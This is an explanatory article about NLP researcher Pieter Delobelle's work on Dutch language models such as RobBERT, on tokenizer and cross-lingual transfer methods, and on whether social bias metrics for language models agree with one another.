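# Pieter Delobelle: Dutch language models and the measurement of bias

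## Career and basic concepts

Pieter Delobelle is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Delobelle's research started at KU Leuven in Belgium and mainly covers building Dutch language models and studying social bias in language models. A language model is a program trained on text to predict missing or following words. Delobelle and two co-authors released RobBERT, the first in a series of Dutch models, in 2020. Social bias in a model can be, for example, a tendency to link certain occupations with men. Many researchers have proposed ways to measure such bias, and Delobelle examines whether those measurements can be trusted. Most of this is joint work, often with the same few people.

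### Doctorate and later posts

Delobelle earned a PhD in KU Leuven's group for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI), working with the computer scientist Bettina Berendt, who also had a post at TU Berlin. The project ran from 19 August 2019 to 7 December 2023, according to the page *Bettina Berendt* on researchportal.be, a database of Flemish research. The database gives the funding as "own budget", meaning the institution's own money rather than an outside grant. It lists the thesis under Delobelle, Luc De Raedt and Berendt, the last two presumably as supervisors.

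The thesis, *Towards Fairer Foundation Models* (2023), combines both lines of work. Its first part surveys measures of bias and finds that they do not agree with one another. The second part, on reducing bias, presents a new method for weakening gender stereotypes in English and Dutch models and shows that adversarial methods, which train a system against an opponent, can give unexpected results. The third part is about Dutch. Delobelle points out that many bias measures have English grammar and Anglo-Saxon culture built into them. For example, the Dutch word *zijn* means both "his" and "to be", and *zij* can mean "she" or "they", so a test that compares English pronouns cannot be translated word for word.

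Delobelle's profile on the social network Bluesky also lists a postdoc at KU Leuven and earlier work at Apple, both without dates. The research with Apple led to a 2024 paper on toxic output, with Xavier Suau as first author. The profile gives Delobelle's current job as large language model (LLM) engineer at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. By April 2025, Delobelle was inviting people at ICLR, a machine learning conference, to Aleph Alpha's session on tokenizers.

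It is less clear whether Delobelle still works at Aleph Alpha. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, November 2025), a paper on correcting biased training data with probabilistic logic, lists Delobelle's affiliations as KU Leuven and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, as does the version in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference (Adriaensen and colleagues, 2026). Delobelle's profile on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed Aleph Alpha among its organisations in March 2025 (Hugging Face, *Pieter Delobelle*), but in 2026 it lists Pleias and no longer Aleph Alpha (Hugging Face, 2026). Delobelle's 2026 profile on the code-sharing site GitHub also lists Pleias, along with a KU Leuven group.

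State of Open Con, a 2026 conference, describes Pleias as a Franco-German startup that trains small open models only on permissively licensed data. Pleias co-founder Anastasia Stasenko coordinated the making of Common Corpus, a very large open collection of training text, and the Dutch part of that collection supplied 63% of the training data for Delobelle's newest Dutch model. Delobelle clearly has some connection with Pleias, but neither profile states a job, and people join organisations on these platforms for many reasons, including a shared dataset. Delobelle's last documented post is still the one at Aleph Alpha, and the most recent evidence of it is the 2026 conference paper.

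### Collaborators

Berendt has been Delobelle's most consistent co-author, from their first joint paper in 2019 to a preprint in 2026. Thomas Winters, a fellow doctoral student at DTAI who studied computational creativity, built RobBERT with them and also wrote about humour with Delobelle.

Delobelle's work on measuring bias grew out of a partnership with the University of Antwerp. Ewoenam Tokpo was researching fairness in machine learning there under Toon Calders, with funding from the Flemish government, according to the university's *ethical constraints new technologies*. The four published a comparison of bias measures in 2022 and a study of attempts to remove gender bias in 2023.

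Delobelle worked with François Remy on moving a trained model from one language to another, which takes far less computation than training a new one. *Tik-to-Tok*, a 2023 paper from this collaboration, refers in its title to translating a model one token at a time.

Giuseppe Attanasio and Zeerak Talat later worked with Delobelle on a more practical criticism of bias measures. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 146 papers that propose such measures and assessed what they call actionability, the degree to which a measure's results enable someone to take informed action. All three also contributed to SHADES, a 2025 collection of stereotypes in 16 languages by more than fifty authors, and Attanasio and Delobelle worked on a language model for Italian.

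### Early and applied work

In Delobelle's first paper with Berendt, *Computational Ad Hominem Detection* (2019), he, Murilo Cunha and colleagues tried to detect personal attacks in online debate automatically. The paper did not deal with Dutch. An ad hominem attack targets the opponent instead of the argument. The group first showed that TF-IDF, a standard technique, was inadequate for detecting such attacks. TF-IDF scores each word by its frequency in a text, lowers the score if the word is common in all texts, and ignores word order. Ignoring word order is a serious handicap here, since the attack "you are an idiot, wrong" shares most of its vocabulary with "you are wrong about idiots".

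Their own machine learning approach reached a recall of 80% on social media data, meaning that it found 80% of the real attacks. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a system that flagged every message would score 100%. Before relying on this approach, a moderator would need to know how many harmless messages it flags. The group also built a demonstration in which the model keeps training as new examples arrive.

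Several later projects applied NLP to public life. In *Measuring Shifts in Attitudes Towards COVID-19 Measures in Belgium* (2022), Scott, Delobelle and Berendt used Twitter to track changes in opinion on the government's pandemic rules. In 2024, Christoph Rauchegger, Sonja Mei Wang and Delobelle classified the topic and sentiment of messages about the "OneLove" controversy at the football World Cup in Qatar, using a method that needs only a few labelled examples.

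Looking for work is another recurring subject. In 2022, Kristen Scott, Wang, Milagros Miceli, Delobelle, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Berendt presented a paper on the algorithmic tools of public employment services from the jobseeker's perspective at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. ResumeTailor, a tool that helps people improve a CV, followed a year later. These projects are small compared with the language models, but they involve a setting in which a biased model would do harm, since systems that read CVs or sort jobseekers can affect people's income.

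### Public remarks on policy

Delobelle's public remarks on AI policy concern training data. On 30 January 2025 Delobelle commented on GEITje, a Dutch language model that Edwin Rijgersberg had made as a hobby. The anti-piracy foundation Stichting Brein had forced the model offline. Delobelle acknowledged that the training text was under copyright, but found it "interesting that Brein went after a hobby project first".

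In the Hugging Face documentation for *RobBERT-2026* (2026), the newest Dutch model, Delobelle argues that the European Union's AI Act "raises the bar on data governance and transparency", while most Dutch models, including earlier versions of RobBERT, were trained on web crawls whose licences and origins nobody can trace for each document. The new model uses only permissively licensed or synthetic text. Delobelle concedes that this reduces quality somewhat and calls the loss "the price of provenance". The title describes the model as "fully EU AI Act-compliant". This is the maker's own judgement, based on the origin of the data, which is one part of what the Act regulates.

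### Basic concepts

*RobBERT*, KU Leuven's 2020 introduction to the model of the same name, contains a sentence that can introduce most of the technical vocabulary: *Ik zie een ___ in mijn tuin* ("I see a ___ in my garden"). The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the gap. These are the ten most probable.

| Dutch word | English | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | lamp | 39.6% |
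| boom | tree | 15.0% |
| camera | camera | 9.0% |
| ster | star | 4.6% |
| stip | dot | 0.9% |
| man | man | 0.9% |
| slang | snake, hose | 0.9% |
| stem | voice | 0.8% |
| bos | wood | 0.8% |
| storm | storm | 0.8% |

Together the ten words have about 73% of the probability, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remainder. *Giraf* gets less than 0.01%. Most people would rank the tree above the lamp, but the model ranks them the other way round because it learned only from which words appear in which sentences.

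RobBERT is a **masked language model**: it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. So are its English predecessors BERT and RoBERTa. With the gap in the middle, the words *in mijn tuin* count as evidence, and they are what makes a giraffe so unlikely. A **generative model**, such as Meta's Llama, produces text by predicting what comes next, and at the same point it has only *Ik zie een* to go on. It gives a whole sentence of *n* words the probability

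P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The difference matters for the study of bias, because a test that asks for the word in a gap suits the first kind of model and fits the second badly.

The probabilities come from **pre-training**, the long first stage of training on a large body of general text. For RobBERT this was 39 GB of Dutch. The training program replaces random words, usually with a special mask symbol and occasionally with another word, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the original words more probable. No one has to label the text, because the original words are the correct answers. Pre-training does take a lot of computing, and the Leuven group used a cluster with about 80 graphics processors for several days.

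**Fine-tuning** is the shorter training that follows, on examples of one task. The developer replaces the head, which is the part of the network that predicts hidden words, with an untrained head for the new task. What the rest of the network learned about Dutch carries over, so a fairly small set of labelled examples is enough. For example, a developer can fine-tune RobBERT on labelled reviews to get a model that tells favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A practical task like this is called a **downstream task**.

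A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. The **tokenizer** splits text into these tokens. A common word like *tuin* can be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. This is harder in Dutch, which writes compounds as one word. A reader sees *tuinstoel*, "garden chair", as *tuin* plus *stoel*, but the usual method, byte-pair encoding, doesn't take such word parts into account. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins pairs that often occur side by side, so it may split the word into *tuins* and *toel* instead. In *BPE-knockout*, Bauwens and Delobelle (2024) removed such harmful joins, which improved Dutch models.

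The model then looks up an **embedding** for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. In RobBERT-2026 the list has 768 entries. A token always starts with the same embedding, but the network then changes the numbers according to the surrounding words. For example, *slang*, seventh in the table, can mean a snake or a hose, so it should end up with different numbers in *de slang sist* ("the snake hisses") and *de slang lekt* ("the hose leaks"). Moving a model to another language means replacing the fixed starting embeddings, while several bias measures use the embeddings from further into the network.

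**Distillation** trains a smaller or altered "student" model to imitate the predictions of a "teacher". Suppose the hidden word was *boom*. Ordinary pre-training would treat *boom* as the only right answer. With distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that *lamp* and *camera* would fit but *giraf* would not. In its basic form, distillation minimizes −Σ p(w) log q(w), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a word, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The minimum is reached when the two agree on every word.

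In the table, *man* appears in sixth place and *vrouw* ("woman") does not appear, so the model gives *vrouw* a lower probability than *storm*. A systematic difference of this kind in a pre-trained model, before it is put to any use, is called **intrinsic bias**. One sentence is very little evidence of it, because newspapers may simply report more men in gardens. A **bias metric** is a procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a number meant to express its social bias. Here it would repeat the comparison over many sentences, for instance ones that mention occupations, and combine the results. The outcome can depend heavily on the choice of sentences and words.

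**Extrinsic bias** is bias in a model's results on a downstream task. For example, if a model fine-tuned to identify people's occupations from short biographies recognises 90% of the male surgeons and 75% of the female ones (invented figures), the gap of 15 percentage points is a measure of extrinsic bias. This bias harms the women whom the model misclassifies. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) found no tangible evidence that models with more intrinsic bias also have more extrinsic bias. Many researchers had relied on that connection when they tested models before release.

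## Building and adapting Dutch language models

In 2019, the usual BERT-style model for Dutch was multilingual BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Results for French and other languages suggested that a model trained on only one language would do better. Around the start of 2020, two groups released such models for Dutch within weeks of each other: BERTje, from the University of Groningen, and RobBERT.

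### RobBERT

RobBERT copies the design of RoBERTa, a 2019 revision of BERT. BERT was trained on two tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another in the original text. RoBERTa's developers dropped the second task after finding that it did not help in the way its inventors intended, so RobBERT was trained only to predict hidden words. The network has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, or weights. Its name comes from the model's prediction of *Rob* for the gap in *Ik heet ___BERT* ("My name is ___BERT").

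The KU Leuven group trained two versions of the model on the Dutch part of OSCAR, a collection of web pages sorted automatically by language. This text has 6.6 billion words and takes up more than three times the space of BERTje's training text, which was more formal. Version 1 kept RoBERTa's original English tokenizer, while version 2 used a new one with 40,000 tokens, built from the Dutch text. The design and training text were otherwise the same, so the difference in performance between the two versions is a fair estimate of the effect of a Dutch tokenizer.

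| Test | RobBERT v1 | RobBERT v2 | BERTje | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of book reviews (accuracy) | 94.4% | 95.1% | 93.0% | – |
| *Die* or *dat*, no fine-tuning (accuracy) | 98.03% | 98.75% | 94.94% | 90.21% |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Named entities (F1 score) | 87.5% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 84.2% |

The group first tested RobBERT by fine-tuning it to tell positive book reviews from negative ones. About 40% of the reviews were too long for the model, so it received only the end of those, where reviewers tend to sum up. The tokenizer mattered most when training examples were scarce. With 10,000 reviews, about half of the training set, version 2 still reached 94.4%, but version 1 fell to 86.7%.

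*Die* and *dat* can both mean "that", and the right choice depends on the gender of the noun, as in *de tuin die* ("the garden that") and *het huis dat* ("the house that"). The group hid the word in about 289,000 sentences from the European Parliament and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The test needs no fine-tuning because the model learned to fill gaps in pre-training. Always choosing the more common word would score 66.7%. RobBERT made about a quarter as many errors as BERTje.

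The models scored almost the same on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Multilingual BERT was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 1,000 training examples or fewer, RobBERT v2 was the best. The fourth test was finding the names of people, places and organisations. The group measured only 84.2% for multilingual BERT, but other researchers had reported 90.9% for the same model, which would beat RobBERT. The scores on this test therefore reflect fine-tuning at least as much as the models themselves.

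### Gender bias in RobBERT

The same 2020 paper includes a fairness evaluation of version 2. The group took a list of English profession names that crowdworkers had rated as more male or more female, translated it into Dutch, and put each profession into three template sentences with a gap for the pronoun. They then compared how high the model ranked the male and female pronouns. In two of the templates, the pronoun refers to the person who has the profession. The third, "___ goes to a [profession]", is a control because the pronoun refers to someone else.

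In the control template, the ranking was unrelated to the gender associated with the profession, as it should be, but the male pronoun ranked higher for every profession. In the other two templates, the ranking did follow the crowdworkers' ratings, but the male pronoun still ranked higher for every profession except *actrice* ("actress"), even for those with a female ending. There seem to be two effects, a general tilt towards men and a stereotype on top of it. The group suspected that the tilt came from web text that covers men more. In later work, Delobelle found that the results of such tests depend heavily on the choice of template.

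The second part of the evaluation looked at extrinsic bias, using the book reviews. The group looked up the gender that reviewers gave in their profiles, which was available for 64% of the reviews, and calculated two measures. The demographic parity ratio compares how often the model predicts "positive" for the two genders:

P(predicted positive | one gender) / P(predicted positive | the other gender).

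The ratio between the model's rates of positive predictions for the two genders was 70.2%, and many researchers regard anything below 80% as unfair. Equal opportunity compares only the reviews that really were positive, and uses the difference between the rates instead of their ratio. That difference was 0.028, which is close to zero. The two measures can diverge if men and women write positive reviews at different rates, since an accurate model will reproduce that difference. For highly positive reviews, however, the model was more accurate when the reviewer was a woman. Women had written 76% of the reviews for which the reviewer's gender was known.

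### RobBERTje and RobBERT-2022

The first successor was a smaller model that takes less computing power to run. In *RobBERTje* ("little RobBERT"), Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2022) used distillation to train student models with half of RobBERT's layers and 74 million parameters. Training required only 1 GB of text and one consumer graphics card. The loss in quality depends on the task. One student scored 92.5% on the book reviews, against 94.4% for its teacher. On natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 83.4% against 84.2%. The gap was larger on named entities, at 82.7% against 89.1%.

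The group also varied the training text. OSCAR consists mostly of short lines, so the later positions in the model's input contain little real text during training. Joining consecutive lines half of the time raised the score on the long book reviews slightly, to 92.9%, but cut accuracy on *die* and *dat* from 98.2% to 96.5%. An even smaller student, with 46 million parameters and proportions that other researchers had calculated to be optimal for English, did worse on every task.

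For gender stereotypes, the group used a measure that corrects for the general tilt towards men. For a sentence such as "___ is a nurse", it calculates

log [P(he | sentence) / P(he | sentence with the profession hidden)]

and subtracts the same quantity for "she". If the model favours "he" in every sentence, both probabilities go up and the tilt cancels out. A positive score means that the profession pulls the pronoun towards the stereotype. The teacher scored 1.10, the three larger students between −0.50 and −0.67, and the smallest 0.04. Delobelle and colleagues concluded that distillation reduces stereotyping. The scores are indeed closer to zero, but three of the four have changed sign, so those students lean against the stereotype instead of being neutral. The proposed explanation is that the teacher's graded probabilities smooth out extreme associations. That is plausible, though the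 experiment did not test it separately. Delobelle later used distillation to reduce bias on purpose, in a method called FairDistillation.

The second successor updated RobBERT, whose training text dated from 2019 and whose tokenizer therefore had no token for *corona*. For *RobBERT-2022*, Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2022) built a second tokenizer from a newer version of OSCAR, added the 2,774 tokens missing from the old tokenizer to it, and continued training from the existing weights on 77 GB of text, using a single graphics card.

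The update helped with new text. Accuracy rose from 73% to 75% in classifying tweets about Belgian COVID-19 measures, and from 74.9% to 76.3% in sorting questions about vaccines. Models trained specially on that subject reached almost 78%. The group also measured pseudo-perplexity, which summarises how well a model predicts each token when only that token is hidden. A value of 8 means the model does about as well as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. On the new text the value fell from 35.9 to 8.2, while on the 2019 text it rose only from 7.8 to 9.4.

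The results on older tasks are less reassuring than the group's conclusion that performance held up. Accuracy at choosing between *die* and *dat* fell from 99.2% to 97.8% after fine-tuning, so there were almost three times as many errors, and the score for recognizing named entities fell from 89.1% to 87.0%. Sentiment analysis appears to improve from 94.4% to 95.1%, but the 2020 paper already reports 95.1% for RobBERT v2 with the full training set. The older model may work just as well for anyone who doesn't need recent vocabulary.

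### The DUMB benchmark

All of these figures come from RobBERT's developers. *DUMB* (de Vries, Wieling and Nissim, 2023) provides an outside check, comparing 14 models on nine Dutch tasks. The team is from Groningen and independent of Leuven, but it is not neutral, because de Vries and Nissim had helped to make BERTje. However, the team searched for the best fine-tuning settings for each model separately and averaged five runs, which is more careful than most earlier comparisons.

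Their main score is relative error reduction, with BERTje as the baseline. If BERTje gets 80% on a task and another model gets 85%, the error falls from 20% to 15%, a reduction of 25%. These are the averages over the nine tasks for some of the models.

| Model | Training language | Size | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT v1 | Dutch | base | −16.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | many | base | −5.8% |
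| BERTje | Dutch | base | 0 |
| RobBERT v2 | Dutch | base | 1.6% |
| RobBERT-2022 | Dutch | base | 3.6% |
| mDeBERTaV3 | many | base | 12.8% |
| XLM-R | many | large | 14.4% |
| DeBERTaV3 | English | large | 15.7% |

The benchmark strongly supports the claim about tokenizers, since version 1 is far behind version 2. It does not show that RobBERT v2 is generally better than BERTje. On the book reviews, de Vries and colleagues found 93.2% for RobBERT v2 and 93.3% for BERTje, while the Leuven group had reported 95.1% and 93.0%. The Leuven group had taken BERTje's figure from its developers' paper instead of fine-tuning the model themselves, which may explain part of the difference. RobBERT v2 was better at detecting abusive language (63.7% against 58.8%) and worse at causal reasoning (58.1% against 62.0%). The causal reasoning task has only 400 training examples, so the claim that RobBERT is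 especially good with little data doesn't hold in general.

Surprisingly, an English model came first on the Dutch tasks. Its size helped, since no large Dutch model of this type existed at the time, but its newer DeBERTaV3 design mattered more. From the pattern across models, de Vries and colleagues estimated that a large Dutch DeBERTaV3 would reach an error reduction of 38%. That estimate rests on 12 observations and is very uncertain, but it is consistent with the direction of Delobelle's next projects. If models trained on English are this good at Dutch tasks, it makes sense to start from one.

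### Repairing a tokenizer

Even a tokenizer built from Dutch text can split compounds badly, for example by dividing *tuinstoel* ("garden chair") into *tuins* and *toel*. Some of the corona tokens added in RobBERT-2022 also don't follow the boundary between *corona* and *maatregelen* ("measures"). Such splits waste part of the vocabulary on fragments, and the same word can have different tokens in different compounds.

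BPE-knockout, by Bauwens and Delobelle, looks for the joins that cause these cuts and removes the tokens they produce. Later joins may depend on those tokens. If a tokenizer builds *tuinstoel* from *tuins*, deleting *tuins* would also make *tuinstoel* impossible to build. BPE-knockout therefore keeps the later join available when it removes the fragment. This brought the cuts closer to real word parts in English, Dutch and German. It also improved Dutch RoBERTa models on tasks that label individual tokens, both new models and existing ones that the two researchers trained further. A developer can therefore repair a poor tokenizer without discarding the model's earlier training.

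### Moving a model to another language

Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder. A new Dutch vocabulary leaves an English model with thousands of tokens that have no embedding. Developers can give these tokens random embeddings, but the rest of the network then receives input it can't use. A common improvement was to keep the embeddings of tokens that both languages share. This works for *computer* but fails for *of*, which means "or" in Dutch.

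Remy, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *Tik-to-Tok*, used translation instead. They looked up each Dutch token in a bilingual dictionary and gave it a weighted average of the embeddings of its English translations. All candidates share 60% of the weight equally, the best match gets another 30%, and the second best gets another 10%. With three candidates, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Many tokens are fragments that no dictionary contains, such as *ingsbedrijf*, the end of a longer compound. The group handled these by training a small model on the dictionary. The model represents words by the letter sequences they contain, so a Dutch fragment ends up close to English tokens with a similar meaning. *Ingsbedrijf* contains *bedrijf* ("company"), and its three nearest English tokens are all forms of "company".

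They tried the method on Frisian, which has about 400,000 native speakers and only 35 MB of text in the OSCAR collection. They converted a Dutch model and measured its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a hidden token. A lower loss is better. After two passes over the Frisian text, the loss was 7.06 with random embeddings, 5.02 with shared tokens and 3.79 with Tik-to-Tok. The drop from 5.02 to 3.79 means the model typically gives the right token about 3.4 times as much probability.

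The group converted French, German and English models to Dutch, training each for a week on one graphics card with about 15% of RobBERT's training text. A converted English model of RobBERT's size did better than RobBERT on natural language inference (86.6% against 84.2%) and sentiment (95.4% against 94.4%), but worse on named entities and part-of-speech tagging. A larger converted model beat RobBERT on named entities too, though it has three times as many parameters. The French model was about as good a starting point as the German one, so a language's closeness to Dutch seems to matter less than one would expect.

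The method worked less well for generative models and for unrelated languages. Remy, Avetisyan and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-Tokenization and Cross-lingual Vocabulary Transfers*, therefore replaced the dictionary with a large collection of translated sentences. A program aligns the words in each pair of sentences and counts how often they match. For example, it matched *vijftien* with "fifteen" about 52% of the time and with "15" about 46% of the time. These frequencies become the weights:

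e(t) = Σ [C(s, t) / C(t)] e(s),

where e is an embedding, C(s, t) is the number of times the new token *t* matched the old token *s*, C(t) is the total number of matches for *t*, and the sum runs over all the old tokens. Suppose *fiets* matches "bicycle" with weight 0.7 and "bike" with weight 0.3, and suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, with invented values:

- e(bicycle) = (0.8, 0.2, −0.4)
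- e(bike) = (0.6, 0.5, 0.1)
- e(fiets) = 0.7 × e(bicycle) + 0.3 × e(bike) = (0.74, 0.29, −0.25)

Tik-to-Tok would have used 0.6 and 0.4 here because its weights depend only on the ranking, not on the actual frequencies. Both methods produce only a starting point, which further training adjusts. When a word splits into several tokens, the method also matches the parts in order. If every part of *vijftien* started with the same average, a generative model couldn't distinguish the first part from the later ones.

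Delobelle ran the Dutch experiments, starting from Mistral-7B, an English generative model with seven billion parameters. After 40 hours of computing on 417 million tokens, the converted model had a perplexity of 11.1, against 21.2 for an existing Dutch model trained on 33 billion tokens. The existing model was much smaller, so this comparison overstates the method's benefit. Unmodified Mistral is a better comparison, and its perplexity was still lower, at 9.4 after adjusting for the different tokenizers. The converted model overtook it only after training on 8.5 billion tokens, with a perplexity of 7.7. On Dutch reading questions, the converted model scored higher than Mistral when the prompt included one worked example (25.8% against 21.3%) but lower without any (9.0% against 14.3%), partly because its answers did not always follow the required format.

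François Remy and Alfiya Khabibullina tested the method on Tatar, which is very different from English and has little text online. The converted model solved 49.3% of a set of word analogies, compared with 25.4% for Mistral trained further with its old tokenizer. The improvement in perplexity was much smaller, 10.96 against 11.43. The converted model summarised Tatar texts about as well as a system that translated them into English, summarised them with Mistral and translated the summaries back.

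The group also built a version that translates English into Tatar, using one set of embeddings for the input and another for the output. Remy and colleagues call this translator state of the art. On short texts it scored 53.7 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, slightly below Microsoft Translator (54.9) and Google Translate (55.5). One of the authors, a native speaker, also compared translations of 125 social media messages, preferring the group's 24 times, Google's 29 times and Microsoft's 10 times. These results are impressive for such a small project, but Google did better on both tests.

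A model's starting embeddings may matter less when there is plenty of text to train on. *SambaLingo* (2024) added Hungarian, Arabic and Thai tokens to a model and compared four ways of setting their embeddings, including random numbers. After 10 billion training tokens, the choice made little difference. None of the four used translations, so this is not a direct test of Delobelle's and Remy's methods, but it suggests that a good starting point mainly reduces the training needed. That would make it most useful for languages like Frisian and Tatar, where developers lack the text to train for longer.

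Giuseppe Attanasio, Delobelle and colleagues made TweetyIta with similar techniques and five billion tokens of Italian. They compared it with many other models on ItaEval, their new collection of tests for language understanding, knowledge and social bias. TweetyIta performed about as well as other adapted models and models made for Italian from the start, but models trained mainly on English ranked highest, much as they had for Dutch.

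### Larger Dutch models and their data

*ChocoLlama* (2024) adapted Meta's Llama-2 to Dutch in two ways, once with its original tokenizer and once with a new Dutch one. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, LoRA replaces *W* with *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. When *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow matrices have width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

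The Dutch tokenizer produced 29.4% fewer tokens for the same text, so about 40% more Dutch fits into the same input. Both adapted models beat the original Llama-2, and the one with the Dutch tokenizer did better than the other, both on standard benchmarks and on a new test in which GPT-4o judged answers to 56 Dutch instructions. Fifty-six instructions are too few to reliably detect small differences, but the result agrees with the comparison of RobBERT's two versions four years earlier, even though Llama-2 is a different kind of model and about sixty times as large.

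The rights to the Dutch text that all of these models need can be a problem, as they were for GEITje. That model was the same size as the converted Mistral, and Delobelle identified its training text as a collection called Gigacorpus. Adapting an English model requires less Dutch text but still raises the legal question. Delobelle's converted Mistral, for example, learned its Dutch from C4, which is also a web crawl.

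## Measuring bias in language models

The bias tests on RobBERT and RobBERTje depend on a few template sentences and a formula. Their developers could have chosen others, as other research groups did. By 2022 about a dozen metrics existed for models like BERT, and it was unclear whether they would give consistent results for the same model.

### How the metrics work

Most intrinsic metrics compare either embeddings or word probabilities. The best-known metric for embeddings is WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of implicit associations. It needs two lists of target words, for example male and female words, and two lists of attribute words, for example words about careers and words about family. For each target word *w*, the test calculates

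u(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where *a* runs over the career words and *b* over the family words. The cosine measures similarity and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. WEAT adds up u(w) for the male words and subtracts the total for the female words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *man* has an average similarity of 0.5 to the career words and 0.3 to the family words, so its value is 0.2. If *woman* has 0.35 and 0.45, its value is −0.1. The score for this pair is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, where zero would mean no difference.

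WEAT suits older models, which have one fixed embedding for each word. BERT changes a word's embedding according to the sentence, so a researcher has to choose a sentence to put the word in. SEAT, a version of WEAT for such models, uses "semantically bleached" templates like "This is the ___", which are supposed to add no relevant meaning. It then compares the embeddings of the classification token, a special token at the start of the input that represents the whole sentence. A variant by Yi Chern Tan and Elisa Celis uses the embedding of the inserted word instead.

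Other metrics use the model's word probabilities directly. DisCo, for example, puts names or professions into a template such as "X likes to ___" and checks whether the model's three most probable words for the gap differ between the genders. The log probability bias score (LPBS) uses the formula from the RobBERTje tests, which compares each pronoun's probability with a baseline, its probability when the profession is also hidden. Here is the calculation for "___ is a nurse", with invented probabilities.

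| Pronoun | Probability | Baseline | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.1 | 0.4 | ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 |
| she | 0.6 | 0.3 | ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 |

The score is −1.39 − 0.69 = −2.08. It is negative because the word *nurse* makes "she" more probable relative to "he". With the profession hidden, "he" is a third more probable than "she", but with *nurse* in place it is only a sixth as probable. The odds of "he" against "she" therefore fall by a factor of eight, which corresponds to a score of −ln 8, or about −2.08.

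Suppose that, in the template "___ applied for the position of nurse", "he" gets 0.45 against a baseline of 0.5, and "she" gets 0.35 against 0.4. The score is ln(0.45/0.5) − ln(0.35/0.4) = 0.03, which indicates practically no stereotype. The model and the profession are the same, but a researcher who used only this template would reach the opposite conclusion.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers. The sentences in each pair differ only in a few words, such as the name of a group, and one of them expresses a stereotype. The metric hides the shared words one at a time and checks in which sentence the model assigns them a higher probability. Su Lin Blodgett, later a co-author of Delobelle's, and colleagues found many ambiguous or faulty sentences in this collection.

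The metrics also differ in what they count as bias. LPBS corrects for a model's general tendency to predict "he", whereas the evaluation of RobBERT treated that tendency as the evidence of bias. The evaluation allowed for some association between pronouns and professions, which is normal in a language with grammatical gender.

### *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) surveyed these metrics and tested whether they agree. If two metrics both measure gender bias accurately, a set of professions that looks more biased on one should also look more biased on the other. They took 30 stereotypically male and 30 stereotypically female professions and drew 20 random subsets of ten from each list. They then used one BERT model to calculate SEAT scores for the subsets with different templates, and correlated the scores,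 where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

Different templates often gave conflicting results. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but the correlation between their results was −0.07. For "It is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" it was −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. The group compared eleven templates, and only 20 of the 55 pairs had a statistically significant correlation, three of them negative. Using the embedding of the inserted word, as Tan and Celis suggested, was clearly more stable but still far from perfect, with 34 significant correlations.

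The group also checked whether the bleached templates really are neutral. They compared the probabilities *p* that BERT gives to gendered words in a template with the probabilities *q* it gives them in "This is the ___", using relative entropy:

D = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)].

The score is zero if the template makes no difference. It was 0.05 for "That is the ___" and 0.22 for "The ___ is here". Two control sentences with obvious content, one about an engineer and one about a nurse, scored 1.49 and 0.72. Delobelle and colleagues concluded that the bleached templates are not fully neutral but are closer to one another than the controls are. That holds for BERT's whole vocabulary, but on gendered words the supposedly bleached "The ___ is a ___" scored 0.83, more than the nurse sentence.

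The choice of embedding also affected the scores. Scores from the classification token in a template correlated at 0.45 to 0.59 with scores from four methods that use the word's own tokens. Those four methods correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.69 to 0.90.

To compare intrinsic and extrinsic bias, the group used five models: two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and multilingual BERT. They ran five intrinsic metrics, each with its original templates and word lists, and three downstream tests. In BiasInBios, a model has to identify people's professions from English biographies, and the test compares how often it is right for men and for women. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The janitor reprimanded the accountant because he got less allowance". A fair model should do equally well whether the pronoun fits the gender stereotype or goes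 against it. A measure called skew uses the same sentences to check whether the model does better for one gender overall.

The three intrinsic metrics based on WEAT agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89. The correlations between BiasInBios and the five intrinsic metrics ranged from −0.80 to 0.47. Their signs mean little, because the sign of a WEAT score depends on which word list comes first, but their strength also varied widely, so the group saw no tangible evidence of a link.

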